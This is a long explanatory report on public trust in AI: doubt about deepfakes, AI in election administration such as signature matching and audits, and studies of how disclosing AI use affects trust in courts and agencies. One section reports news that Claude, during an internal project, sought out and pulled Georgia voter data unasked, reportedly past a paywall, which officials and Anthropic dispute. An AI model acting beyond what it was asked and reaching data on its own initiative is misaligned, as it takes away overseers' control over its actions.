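Officials can also call real evidence fake by mistake. Ternovski and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania woman whom police arrested and accused of making a deepfake of teenage cheerleaders vaping. The arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye". Forensic experts later found no sign that anyone had manipulated the footage.

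General doubt also hurts officials who are telling the truth. Schiff and colleagues report that in Gabon, an allegation that a video of the president in good health was a deepfake helped set off a failed military coup. The encyclopedia article cites a March 2026 report that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a "proof of life" video amid doubts spread by AI. A government can't easily end such a rumour with another video, because people who suspect the first one have the same reason to suspect the second.

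Whether people accept a recording may depend more on their politics than on its content. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined comments on a March 2024 post containing an AI-generated recording of Sudan's military leader, General al-Burhan, supposedly ordering soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Commenters mostly distrusted the post, but only 10.3% of the comments mentioned AI. In the rest, people relied largely on who had posted the recording and whether it fitted their political views. People who comment on such posts probably hold stronger views than most. Still, if others judge recordings in the same way, a court that many people already distrust will struggle to convince them that a video is real, however good its forensic evidence.

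## Suspicion of AI in the running of elections

An election disappoints everyone who backed the losing side at once, whereas court rulings disappoint litigants one at a time. Those voters have a motive to doubt the result, and officials have only a few weeks to persuade them before the winners take office. Courts can rehear a case if the judgment is in doubt, but rerunning a national election is slow and expensive, and voters may have changed their minds by then.

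### The gap between winners and losers

Supporters of the losing side trust the vote count less even when nobody mentions AI. *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) reports that before the 2020 US presidential election, 61% of Donald Trump's opponents and 56% of his supporters had confidence in the national vote count. Afterwards the figures were 88% and 28%, so the gap grew from 5 points to 60. Trump's claims of fraud probably widened it, and a loss without them might have reduced his supporters' trust less.

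The gap remained in April 2024, when Imagining the Digital Future (2024), a research centre at Elon University, polled 1,020 American adults. 83% of Democrats were confident that votes would be accurately cast and counted that year, while 60% of Republicans were not. Confidence also changes between elections, and a later poll reported by PBS found it 10 points lower than in October 2024.

Losing voters who hear a rumour about AI would probably have had low trust anyway, so to measure the rumour's effect, researchers would need to compare them with similar losing voters who had not heard it. If the rumour cut the share of confident voters from 28% to 23%, researchers would need about 1,200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

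### Where AI can enter an election

Election offices can use AI to compare signatures on postal ballots, look for outdated entries on the voter roll, translate notices and answer the public's questions through a chatbot. A mistake in any of these tasks can deprive someone of their vote. A chatbot might give the wrong deadline, or a program might confuse a living voter with a dead person who had the same name and date of birth. An interviewee in Georgetown McCourt School's *Bringing AI to the Ballot Box* warns that using AI to look for dead people or non-citizens on the rolls can harm voters and undermine trust, partly because data entry errors are common. Many local offices also lack the skills and money to adopt AI.

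The legal count normally involves no AI. In most of the United States, voters mark a paper ballot and a scanner checks fixed positions on it for marks, much as a machine grades a multiple-choice test. News organisations use statistical models to project winners, but these projections have no legal force. According to America 2.0's *Election 2026* (2026), a newsletter's tracker of risks to the midterms, more than 10,000 jurisdictions run American elections, voters cast nearly every vote on paper, and every state audits its results.

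### How signature matching works

Signature matching is the use of AI that most directly affects whether a vote counts. Movement Advancement Project's *Mail Ballot Verification* lists 39 states, plus Washington, D.C., that check postal ballots by matching signatures or other identifying information. Most offices have people do the comparison, but some use software first. In 2020, nearly 30 counties in at least eight states did so, according to Marketplace's *Robots will be verifying some of our ballots. Can we trust them?*

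The voter signs the return envelope, and the election office compares that signature with one or more on file, often from a voter registration form or a driving licence. Vote at Home's *Signature Verification*, a guide from a group that promotes postal voting, notes that several signatures let officials see how a person's handwriting has changed.

Where an office uses software, the program gives each pair of signatures a similarity score. If the score is above a threshold that people have set, the office can accept the envelope without anyone looking at it. Staff compare the signatures themselves if the score is lower. If they also see a mismatch, many states require them to contact the voter, who can "cure" the ballot by confirming that the signature is genuine. The office rejects the ballot if the voter doesn't reply in time.

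A higher threshold for matching signatures stops more ballots that somebody else signed, but it also sends more genuine ballots to review. Officials or legislators must decide how many valid votes are worth risking to stop one improper vote, because no program can determine that.

### How a low error rate rejects valid ballots

Suppose a county receives 100,000 postal ballots, 100 of them signed by someone other than the voter. The software scores 5% of the genuine signatures and 90% of the improper ones below the threshold. Reviewers then clear 80% of the genuine signatures they see and 20% of the improper ones. Of the voters whose genuine signatures are still in doubt, 60% cure their ballots in time, and nobody cures an improper ballot.

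| Stage | Genuine signatures | Signed by someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Envelopes received | 99,900 | 100 |
| Software scores them below the threshold | 4,995 | 90 |
| Reviewers also see a mismatch | 999 | 72 |
| Nobody cures the ballot in time | 400 | 72 |

The county rejects only 0.4% of valid ballots, but these make up 85% of the ballots it rejects. If it raised the threshold so that the software flagged 10% of genuine signatures and 95% of those that weren't genuine, it would reject about 800 valid ballots and 76 improper ones. That is 400 more valid ballots and four more improper ones than it rejects now.

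These rates are invented, but real races can be decided by fewer votes than that. Fortune (2024) reported that candidates won some legislative seats in Clark County, Nevada, by several hundred votes that year, and a seat on the North Las Vegas city council by nine. More than half of the state's rejected postal ballots came from that county. Nationally, officials reject about 1% of postal ballots for all reasons, according to *Validating Vote-by-Mail Ballots* (2026). The Stanford-MIT Healthy Elections Project's *Behind the Scenes of Mail Voting* (2021) found that the share of rejected ballots fell in 2020 but the number rose, because about 73 million people voted by mail.

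Human review may not be a neutral standard for judging the software. Election offices reject postal ballots at different rates by race and ethnicity, and people often attribute the gap to voters' circumstances, such as language barriers. *Bureaucratic Bias or Voter-Side Factors?* (Herndon, Oskooii and Rios, 2025) used Washington State's ballot records to examine whether signature reviewers contribute to it. A dissertation by Herndon (2026) includes an online experiment on White people's racial attitudes and the rejection of signatures. If reviewers are biased, a program could reduce that bias, or repeat it if trained on the reviewers' past decisions.

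### What the public accepts

The most relevant experiment, *Signed, Sealed, Counted?*, tested how Americans react when people, software or a mixture of both check ballot signatures. Respondents trusted automated and non-automated checks about equally. They had no clear idea how confident a system should be before an office rejects a ballot. When a mistake occurred, they blamed election officials more than algorithms, though this depended on the type of error and the respondent's party. An election office may therefore be blamed even when it attributes a mistake to its software.

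*In cyber we trust?* (Murray and Albert, 2025) studied simpler technology with 800 American adults in June and July 2022. In one experiment, participants read about a polling place that checked voters in with either an electronic or a paper poll book, the list of people entitled to vote there, and then rated the election's legitimacy from 0 to 10. Ratings were 0.31 points lower for the electronic version (d of about 0.16), a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11). After adjusting for how fair participants thought the procedure was, the drop was 0.24 points, just short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.052).

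Murray and Albert conclude that electronic poll books reduce legitimacy, but their evidence is too weak to support this. They dropped the 41% of participants who failed a question about what they had read, which left 304 people in the electronic group and only 169 in the paper group. If the groups started out about equal, the paper group lost many more people, and those who remained in the two groups may not be comparable. A second experiment, on letting voters identify themselves by face or fingerprint, found no detectable effect. Nearly 50 countries use fingerprints to register or identify voters, so the result might differ in places where people are used to the practice.

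The wording of polls also matters. In an earlier survey by Pew Research Center, 77% of Americans favoured removing inaccurate and duplicate registrations from voter lists "using automatic methods". But 62% opposed removing people because they had not voted recently, which a computer could also do automatically. Respondents seem to have cared more about the reason for removing someone than about the automation. The question did not mention AI, and they may have imagined only a search for duplicates.

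Democrats and Republicans disagree about postal voting, which could affect how people see any software used in it. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 3,554 adults that August and found that 83% of Democrats and Democratic leaners supported letting anyone vote by mail, while 68% of Republicans and Republican leaners opposed it. A Republican who distrusts software that checks signatures may distrust postal ballots rather than the software.

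Much of the research on AI and elections concerns campaigns rather than the running of elections. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), for example, includes a survey of 1,199 Americans about whether particular uses of AI worried them or broke a norm. People's dislike of a party's deepfake is weak evidence of whether they would accept a county's use of signature-checking software.

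### Claude and Georgia's voter data

Nine days before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, Curi and Isenstadt (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had sought out and pulled the data without anyone asking it to. *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reported that this happened during an internal project.

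Georgia's secretary of state disputed that the information was behind a paywall, saying it was available through the state's free public Data Hub. Compton (2026), in *Claude AI accessed publicly available Georgia voter data, Anthropic confirms*, reported that state officials also said Claude had not entered the voter registration system. Wickert and Groves (2026), in *Artificial intelligence bot accesses Georgia voting data*, reported that Anthropic told them the model had changed no voting records and obtained no individual ones. Anthropic said it had taken "only aggregate counts", which anyone could work out from data the state sells.

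The company and the state therefore agreed that no record had changed, but disagreed about whether the data was free. Someone who read only the first headline could reasonably have concluded that an AI had broken into the voter rolls. No published poll appears to have measured whether the story affected Georgians' confidence in the election.

### Fraud claims in the 2026 midterms

Many false claims about machines spread during the midterms, but the prominent ones do not appear to have blamed AI. The most serious followed a real fault in Westchester County, New York, where a programming error stopped scanners from accepting ballots when the polls opened. Voters put their completed ballots in bags for staff to process later, and a judge let officials move thousands of them to a secure warehouse. Associated Press' *False accusations and unverified claims quickly spread about Election Day voting*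 (2026) describes posts accusing Democrats of cheating, but Mike Lawler, the Republican congressman whose seat was at stake, told reporters there were "no shenanigans".

In Tennessee, Dolly Parton's sister said that a voting machine had switched her vote, but officials found no evidence that it had (Nissenbaum, 2026, *Dolly Parton’s sister claimed a voting machine switched her vote*). The elections head in Sevier County said that tests had found no equipment errors and blamed such reports on sensitive touchscreens. Complaints stopped after staff gave voters styluses, according to *Rumor Control*, a page by the activist group 50501 Vets Election Watch.

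Other claims came from misread figures. Lead Stories' *NO Evidence 90,000 Drop In Votes In Nevada District 2 House Race* (2026) traces one to the Associated Press, which had typed a wrong number into its tally and quickly corrected it. The man who posted about the drop called it suspicious but admitted he had no evidence of fraud. Lead Stories' *20 Million New Blue Votes Are NOT Confirmed* (2026) covers a chart that compared the 2022 results with projections for 2026, which people took as proof that Democratic votes had come from nowhere. Lead Stories' *NO Evidence There Was A Signal Connected To A Foreign Wi-Fi Device* (2026) reports that fact-checkers also found no evidence for a claim linking a Michigan vote-counting machine to a foreign Wi-Fi device.

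People who want to reject an election result evidently don't need AI to do it. They already have stories about hacked machines and dishonest officials, and an accusation about AI might replace one of those without persuading anyone new. The size of the defeat may also matter. *'Too big to rig'* (Cohen, 2026) describes how the Democrats' landslide divided activists who had denied earlier results, some of whom accepted that the Republicans had lost.

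### Paper records and audits

A paper ballot lets officials check a result without knowing what software produced it. Politicians can dismiss a real video as fake much more easily than they can dismiss a box of ballots that both parties have watched over. In a risk-limiting audit, officials inspect a random sample of ballots by hand and count every ballot if the sample doesn't support the reported result strongly enough.

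Suppose the reported winner's lead is a share m of all ballots. Changing one vote from the loser to the winner alters the lead by two votes, so the software must have misread at least m/2 of the ballots if the wrong candidate won. In the simplest version of the audit, officials compare each sampled ballot with the machine's record of it. The chance that n random ballots include none of the misread ones is at most:

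(1 − m/2)^n

With a lead of 2%, a sample of 299 ballots brings this chance below 5%, however many people voted. With a lead of 0.2%, the sample needs about 3,000 ballots. A race decided by nine votes needs a full hand count. The calculation is the same whether the fault lies in an AI model, a hacked scanner or a programming error, as long as the paper ballots are complete and nobody has tampered with them.

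These audits check only the ballots that officials accepted. In the signature example, even a perfect audit would miss all 400 valid ballots that the county rejected, because they would never enter the count. To find them, officials would have to recheck the rejected envelopes separately.

An audit also has to convince people. In *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues ran experiments with 2,000 Americans and found that how officials conduct an audit, including who carries it out, affected confidence much more than what the audit finds, unless it uncovers exceptionally large errors. This fits the research on procedural justice, but it also means that an audit that looks well run could reassure people more than its results justify.

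### Explaining safeguards in advance

Carey and colleagues compared two ways of countering fraud claims. In "prebunking", people read about election safeguards before they encounter false claims. In the other, people read statements from politicians or judges who vouched for an election their own side had lost. A control group read something unrelated to politics.

The first two experiments took place around the 2022 US midterms and after Brazil's presidential election that year, which Jair Bolsonaro lost. According to Scientific American, the first had nearly 3,800 participants and the second had more than 2,900. The table shows the percentage in each group who gave a trusting answer just after reading.

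| Measure | Control | Own side vouches | Prebunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans who thought Biden rightfully won in 2020 | 71.8 | 76.1 | 75.4 |
| Republicans who thought so | 32.5 | 43.8 | 38.5 |
| Brazilians confident in the 2022 election | 56.6 | 64.2 | 63.4 |
| The third of Brazilians who liked Bolsonaro most | 20.0 | 28.5 | 28.2 |

Both approaches helped, often with the largest effects among people most likely to believe in fraud. But even the best result left more than half of Republicans unpersuaded. In the American follow-ups one and two months later, the effects of own-side statements had mostly become too small to detect, while prebunking still reduced some beliefs about fraud. Brazil's voting machines leave no paper record that anyone can check, so explanation can apparently raise confidence without one.

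A third experiment, in the United States in January 2023, tested whether prebunking should start with a warning that people may try to mislead the reader. Among Republicans, 41.3% of the control group believed false statements about elections, compared with 24.4% of those who read about the safeguards with a warning and 19.7% of those who read about them without one. The facts about safeguards seem to have reduced false beliefs, while the warning may have made some readers more suspicious, as warnings about deepfakes did. Among participants overall, the share who expressed confidence in elections was already high and hardly changed.

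Correcting rumours one at a time looks less promising. Carey et al. (2024) cite an earlier study in which fact-checks of specific fraud claims did not raise overall confidence in US elections. Nathan Walter, a communications scholar who was not involved in the 2025 research, told Scientific American that he also doubts a single message can offset regular exposure to misinformation.

All these experiments tested claims about fraud in general, not about AI. Explaining paper ballots and audits should counter a rumour that AI changed the count about as well as it counters other rumours of a changed count. It would do less for a voter who thinks a program wrongly rejected her signature, because software may have been involved. Officials would have to explain to her how they set the software's threshold for matching signatures and who looked at her envelope afterwards.

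## What disclosing AI use does to trust

When an election office explains how its software checks signatures, some voters learn about the software who would otherwise never have known. Every court or agency that uses AI has to choose whether to disclose it. Disclosure will make some people trust the institution less straight away, including people who had suspected nothing, but if it stays silent, somebody else may reveal the use later.

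*I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?*, an article on the website of the Mexican business school EGADE, refers to surveys in which most people thought others should disclose AI use but many hesitated to disclose their own.

### Thirteen experiments on admitting AI use

The best-known evidence is *The transparency dilemma* (2025), in which Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona report 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Participants judged supervisors, professors, analysts, designers and investment funds, among others. The tasks included routine emails, tax refund estimates and advertisement design. In every experiment, participants had less trust in those who disclosed AI use than in those who did not.

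Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports three of the results. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. These percentages measure how far trust fell, not how many people lost it.

The grading experiment comes closest to a court or agency, because a professor makes decisions that students have to live with. Glessmer (2025), who writes a blog on university teaching, reports that in one comparison group the professor said a teaching assistant had helped with the grading, and in the other the professor didn't mention any help. Students had less trust in the professor who disclosed AI use than in the professor in either comparison group, so they were not simply objecting to delegated grading.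 A judge who discloses AI use might likewise lose more trust than one who mentions a law clerk. However, the Kenyan study of computer research, which was about courts, found no such difference.

Schilke and Reimann also tried gentler wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed its output, but trust still fell. It fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, which suggests that judges who disclosed AI use would lose some trust even if a rule required every judge to disclose it. Trust fell less among people who liked technology or thought AI accurate. Familiarity with AI and frequent use of it made no clear difference.

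Participants had less trust in a person who used AI than in an AI system that did the same task alone. The researchers attribute this to uncertainty about what role the person played. But in the experiment by Fine and colleagues, a judge who consulted AI was viewed more favorably than one who relied on it entirely, though a judge remained responsible in both versions.

Trust fell most when a third party revealed the AI use, for example after running a text through a detector. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, conclude that openness may still be the better policy. That depends on how likely exposure is, since a person whose AI use never comes to light loses no trust.

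These experiments mostly concern individuals, firms and teachers, not public authorities. People who dislike how a designer or investment fund works can choose another, but they can't choose another court. A court may also have goodwill that a stranger in a vignette lacks. The participants' nationality is another limit. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026), a study of Denmark and Romania, notes that the disclosure experiments it reviews all used American, Dutch or British samples.

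### Why disclosure makes people uneasy

Schilke and Reimann attribute the trust penalty to a loss of legitimacy, and three of the 13 experiments support this. They use "legitimacy" to mean the perception that someone's conduct is proper and acceptable in its setting, which is different from the belief that an institution has the right to decide. The experiments therefore show that disclosure can make a way of working seem inappropriate, but they don't show that it makes people reject an authority's decisions.

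In a follow-up on what people find inappropriate, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann (2026) asked 94 Americans to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter from the managing director dismissing a colleague. Some then saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a loading wheel. Average trust in the director was 2.81 without the disclosure and 2.38 with it, a drop of 15% (d = 0.46).

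Participants who learned that the director had used ChatGPT also thought the director's way of working was less typical, and they saw the director as less committed to the job and less authentic. Commitment and authenticity resemble what Tyler calls trustworthy motives. Schilke and Reimann propose that people first notice something unusual and then question the person's commitment and authenticity. Their data fit that order but cannot establish it, because they measured these perceptions without varying each one independently.

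If people react this way because AI is unusual, the penalty should shrink as AI becomes common in office work. Schilke and Reimann raise this possibility, but their experiments do not follow anyone over time. Some people already do not object. In a related part of the study, 130 people were asked about a human resources manager who said she used ChatGPT to screen job applicants. Asked whether they would have concerns about how appropriate this was, 76 said yes and 54 said no.

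Participants in the warehouse experiment who saw only the loading wheel presumably assumed that the director had written the letter. The difference in trust therefore reflects both learning that AI was used and hearing it disclosed. The 2025 experiments suggest that disclosure itself reduces trust, because it did so even when the audience already knew that AI was involved. But much of the trust an institution keeps by staying silent probably depends on people not knowing about the AI use, and the institution loses that trust if they find out.

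### What readers take a label to mean

Readers tend to interpret the ambiguous label "AI-generated" in the least flattering way. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed this in two experiments. In the first, almost 2,000 Americans saw 16 news headlines and rated either how accurate they were or how willing they would be to share them. An AI label lowered the ratings by 2.66 percentage points, whereas a label calling a headline false lowered them by 9.33. The AI label had about the same effect when the researchers wrongly applied it to headlines written by journalists.

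In the second experiment, about 3,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom saw ten headlines. Some got no explanation of the AI label, while others read one of three definitions. The table shows how the label changed ratings on a six-point scale, compared with unlabeled headlines.

| What participants read about the label | Effect on ratings |
|---|---|
| No definition | −0.10 |
| AI improved the clarity and style of a journalist's article | No clear effect |
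| AI wrote a first draft from a journalist's sources | No clear effect |
| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | −0.08 |

People given no definition of the label reacted much like those told that AI had done everything. Altay and Gilardi conclude that readers assume full automation unless told otherwise. The labels had tiny effects, and neither experiment found that they reduced trust in news generally.

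This assumption is riskier for courts than for newspapers, because judges in the experiment by Fine and colleagues lost about twice as much legitimacy by relying on AI alone as by consulting it. If a court says only that it "used AI" and readers assume that AI decided the case, a judge who only consulted it could lose as much legitimacy as one who relied on it alone.

It is unclear why explaining AI's limited role removed the penalty for headlines when similar assurances failed in Schilke and Reimann's experiments. One possible reason is attention. Altay and Gilardi asked participants what the definition meant and then showed it to them again, which a court can't do with people who skim a ruling. Another possible reason is that headline readers judged a text, whereas Schilke and Reimann's participants judged a person. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes an experiment by Rae in which disclosing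 AI use did not change how much people trusted a text's quality, but made its creator seem less qualified and less hard-working. A litigant may similarly accept that a ruling states the law correctly and still think the judge made too little effort.

A longer explanation can also backfire. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), 40 people read news stories with no disclosure, one line about AI use or a detailed account of it. Only the detailed account lowered trust. The study was too small to rule out a modest loss from the single line, but its result is a reason to doubt that more detail is always better.

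### A public health agency that kept quiet

The closest test involving a public authority, *The Disclosure Dilemma* by Long, Oyewole and colleagues, directly compared disclosing AI use with having it exposed. The study surveyed 1,500 American adults in December 2024. All participants saw four real social media posts by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, on subjects such as strep throat and hearing loss. As far as the researchers knew, people had made all four posts.

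Depending on the group, the posts carried no statement about AI, a denial that the CDC had used it, a label saying AI had edited the message, or a label saying AI had generated it. A fifth group saw unlabelled posts and then read that, according to recent news reports, the CDC had been using AI for such messages and had chosen not to disclose it.

Upfront disclosure lowered the CDC's trustworthiness rating by 0.01 points on a seven-point scale, which is indistinguishable from no change. When the CDC concealed its AI use and was exposed, the rating fell by 0.51 points, or about 0.36 standard deviations. Most of the damage therefore seems to have come from the concealment rather than the AI use itself. The experiments on government decisions could not measure this extra resentment.

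The loss of trust may have been larger because the exposure message described a general practice, stated explicitly that the CDC had decided to conceal it, and was the last thing people read before rating the agency. But the message mentioned no mistakes. Real exposure often begins with a mistake, as it did for Judge Wingate in Mississippi, and might then reduce trust more.

Labels also lowered the credibility of the posts themselves, by 0.18 points, and "edited" did no better than "generated". People learned less from labelled posts too. Long and colleagues report a 17% loss, but in their model the odds of answering a question correctly were 17% lower, which is a smaller effect. Someone who would otherwise have answered 80% of the questions correctly would answer about 77%. Even that could matter to a health agency, but a court needs the losing side to accept its rulings more than it needs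 readers to remember them.

Denying AI use did not clearly make the posts more credible than saying nothing about it, and disclosing it upfront did not clearly make the CDC seem more transparent than staying silent. An agency can therefore expect little praise for disclosing, and the main benefit is that nobody can later expose it for hiding its AI use.

### What people do when an employer discloses AI

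Field experiments on recruitment measure people's behaviour as well as their stated views. In *No Thanks, Dear AI!*, Keppeler (2024) worked with a public organisation that was approaching potential job candidates directly. In this preregistered experiment with 2,000 people, candidates were significantly less interested in an offer when the organisation disclosed that it had used AI.

*AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* describes a larger experiment with 4,562 jobseekers. Participation was about a quarter lower among those told that AI would match them with employers than among those told that people would do it or told nothing. Distrust may not be the only reason. The study examined how AI affects the competition jobseekers expect, and some may have stayed away because they expected more rivals.

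Both experiments concern people who could walk away without losing anything. A visa applicant or a defendant usually can't, so a loss of trust would have to appear in other ways, such as more appeals or slower compliance. The German experiment on official letters is closer to that situation, because the letters disclosed the automation and people rated those decisions less fair. But the letters disclosed full automation, and few judges or officials would have full automation to disclose.

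### Studies that found little or no penalty

Several experiments have found that disclosing AI use does not always reduce trust. *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (Long, 2025) tested 997 people's reactions to news stories. In the preliminary results, a byline crediting AI, alone or with a person, did not significantly lower credibility, but revealing concealed AI use afterwards did, for both the story and its source. This matches the CDC result and suggests that concealment damages trust more reliably than disclosure.

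In another study, described in the University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows*, participants completed an online application exercise for a role they wanted and learned whether they had been accepted. Their sense of fairness also did not seem to depend on whether a hiring manager, an algorithm or a manager using an algorithm had decided. Most studies of disclosure ask people to judge decisions that don't affect them, whereas these applicants had just been accepted or rejected. As in the vaccine experiment in Germany, people who care about an outcome may pay less attention to who or what produced it.

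Labeling an argument as AI-generated may also not make it less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, reports that the messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average, whether the label credited AI or a human expert. Most participants believed the labels. A well-reasoned ruling might therefore still persuade a reader who knows AI helped to write it, although a litigant with money at stake will probably be harder to persuade than someone reading about college sport.

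Other research on news points the opposite way. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* reports that an "AI-generated" label cut trust in stories by 7 to 14 percentage points in two experiments with more than 4,000 participants. *Feeling iffy about generative AI* found negative effects for every kind of disclosure it tested, but they varied with readers' politics, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences*, which covers work with ten newsrooms in three countries, found both gains and losses in trust.

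The loss of trust from disclosing AI use is common but far from universal. It appears most consistently when people judge an individual who admits to using AI, and less consistently when they judge an established institution or the content of a message. A judge who signs a ruling is both an individual and a representative of an institution, so it is hard to predict which result would apply.

### When disclosure costs less than silence

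An institution that has used AI can compare the expected costs. Let D be the trust it loses by disclosing the use, E the trust it loses if someone else exposes it, and p the chance of exposure. Silence costs p × E on average, so disclosure costs less when:

D < p × E

If disclosing AI use lowers trust by 16 points, the figure from the grading experiment, and being exposed lowers it by 24, which is an assumption, then disclosure loses less trust on average only when the probability of exposure, p, is above 16 ÷ 24, or two-thirds. Few single decisions carry that high a risk of exposure.

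But courts and agencies make many decisions, and one exposure may be enough to cause the damage. If each decision has a chance q of exposure, the chance of at least one exposure in n decisions is:

p = 1 − (1 − q)^n

With a 1% chance for each decision, p passes two-thirds at the 110th decision. With a 2% chance it takes 55 decisions, and with a 0.1% chance about 1,100. A busy trial judge could make 110 decisions within months.

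The threshold depends heavily on how much trust is lost. The table compares the illustrative numbers with the CDC experiment's estimates. The experiment's estimate of the trust lost through disclosure, 0.01, is uncertain, so the last row uses the largest loss reasonably compatible with the data.

| Costs | Disclosure (D) | Exposure (E) | p must exceed | Decisions needed at 1% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
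| Illustrative | 16 | 24 | 67% | 110 |
| CDC, best estimate | 0.01 | 0.51 | 2% | 2 |
| CDC, high disclosure cost | 0.17 | 0.51 | 33% | About 40 |

An agency in the CDC's position should therefore disclose its AI use unless exposure is very unlikely, but someone who faces the illustrative losses of trust could reasonably risk staying silent for a few decisions. If exposure damaged trust no more than disclosure, staying silent would never do more damage than disclosing.

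The calculation assumes that disclosure and exposure each reduce trust only once. That is plausible if a court makes one public announcement that covers its later rulings, and if exposures after the first scandal do no further harm. If each new exposure lowered trust by another 24 points, disclosure would become the less harmful choice after 67 decisions instead of 110.

Silence can lose more trust than disclosure if news of an exposure spreads. Suppose a court puts a notice of AI use on 1,000 rulings, each for a different litigant, and each litigant then trusts the court 16 points less. The total loss is 16,000 points. If the court stays silent and each exposure reaches only the litigant concerned, the expected loss is 1,000 × 1% × 24, or 240 points. But if news of one exposure reaches all 1,000 litigants, the loss is 24,000 points, and an exposure is almost certain with that many rulings.

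The second assumption is that exposures are independent, meaning that one decision's exposure does not make another's more or less likely. In practice, a single event may expose every decision. If the only real risk is a 1% chance that a former clerk will talk, p stays at 1% however many rulings the court issues, and silence looks safer than the formula suggests. But rulings remain public for decades and detectors may improve, so a ruling that looks safe today could still be exposed later.

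The formula also includes only the institution's own loss of trust. A litigant who doesn't know that AI summarised the evidence has less reason to look for mistakes the summary might contain, and that harm is the same whether or not anyone later exposes the court's use of AI. A judge may owe people this information even where, according to the formula, the court would lose less trust by staying silent.

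The formula also does not cover an institution that lies about using AI or mistakenly denies it. The CDC in the experiment had kept quiet, whereas the chief constable of West Midlands Police twice told MPs that his force had not used AI. Nobody appears to have measured how much trust an institution loses when its AI use is exposed after a denial, but the loss is probably greater than after silence, because people can resent the false statement as well as the secrecy.

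## Disclosure rules and safeguards that change the public's response

Admitting AI use often reduces trust, but an institution can pair the admission with safeguards, such as an explanation of the decision or a chance to contest it before a person. Experiments on these safeguards are fairly encouraging. Courts have been more cautious in their own rules. California requires disclosure only in rare cases, while Quebec's courts restrict how judges use AI but do not require them to disclose it.

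### Explanation, notice and a hearing

In an experiment described in *AI in the Public Eye*, 932 Finnish civil servants judged automated assessments of what families need from child welfare services. The researchers varied whether the authority disclosed the algorithm and how much a person was involved in the decision. Both disclosure and human involvement considerably raised perceived legitimacy.

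Civil servants know how such services work, and none of them was assessing their own children, so the researchers planned the same experiment with a representative sample of Finns in spring 2024. They expected citizens to be more reluctant than civil servants to leave the decision to an algorithm, and to care more about disclosure. If the researchers are right, officials who rely on their own judgment of what is acceptable will underestimate how much families want to be told.

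*What Do People Want From Algorithms?* (Haim and Yogev, 2025) reports a conjoint experiment in which 1,213 American adults each judged five proposals to use an algorithm in a government programme. The proposals varied at random in nine features. Participants found an algorithm more acceptable if the agency explained its decisions, gave notice, offered a hearing and kept a person involved. Accuracy mattered most to their ratings of efficiency, while the policy area mattered most to their ratings of fairness and acceptability.

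Horvath and colleagues' British participants, by contrast, cared much more about accuracy than about human involvement. This difference may be partly because they chose the better of two systems, while the Americans rated acceptability, fairness and efficiency separately. An agency that advertises its software's accuracy may convince people that it is efficient but not that it is fair.

Explaining a decision also seems to raise trust more than letting outsiders inspect the algorithm. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, a Dutch scholar of public administration, found this in experiments published in 2023 that used a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud, though the effects were not consistent across the two cases. Some of the gain in trust extended to the official who had used the algorithm. His result fits the experience of Ofqual, which published its method but could not explain individual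 grades.

### Accepting a vote one has lost

Most of these participants read about somebody else's case. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) instead gave all 181 participants decisions that went against their stated preferences. The decisions concerned a higher minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and whether employers should favour domestic workers.

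The experiment varied whether participants first spent about 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions, and whether they saw a chart that placed other interviewees according to how strongly an AI model predicted they would support the proposal. Participants who saw the chart had to open three profiles of people with different views, listen to clips of them describing their experiences, and guess how each would vote.

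The chart raised perceived legitimacy, trust and understanding of other people's views. It did not consistently make participants more willing to engage with people who disagreed with them, perhaps because it also showed them how divided the group was. With about 90 people on each side of the comparison, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

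In the study by Fulay and colleagues, the screen with each proposal carried a notice that an AI model had generated it from interviews. The researchers did not vary this notice, so the study did not test the effect of disclosure. It tested whether losers accept a result more readily once they have heard from the people on the other side. A court can't offer a convicted defendant that kind of exchange, but an election office or a regulator that consults the public could.

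### Why disclosure can seem both to raise and to lower trust

Disclosing AI use always lowered trust in Schilke and Reimann's 13 experiments. The Finnish study made a different comparison, so its result may not contradict theirs.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Trust or legitimacy |
|---|---|---|
| Schilke and Reimann | Someone who admits using AI and someone who does not mention it | Lower with disclosure |
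| Long and colleagues | A health agency that labels posts as AI-made and one that does not mention AI | No clear difference |
| *AI in the Public Eye* | Automated assessments with and without disclosure | Higher with disclosure |
| Haim and Yogev | Government algorithms with and without notice, explanation or a hearing | Higher with each safeguard |

If nobody mentions AI, readers tend to assume a person did the work, and disclosure corrects that assumption. The Finnish civil servants judged an automated assessment in every version, so an authority that did not disclose the algorithm probably looked secretive to them.

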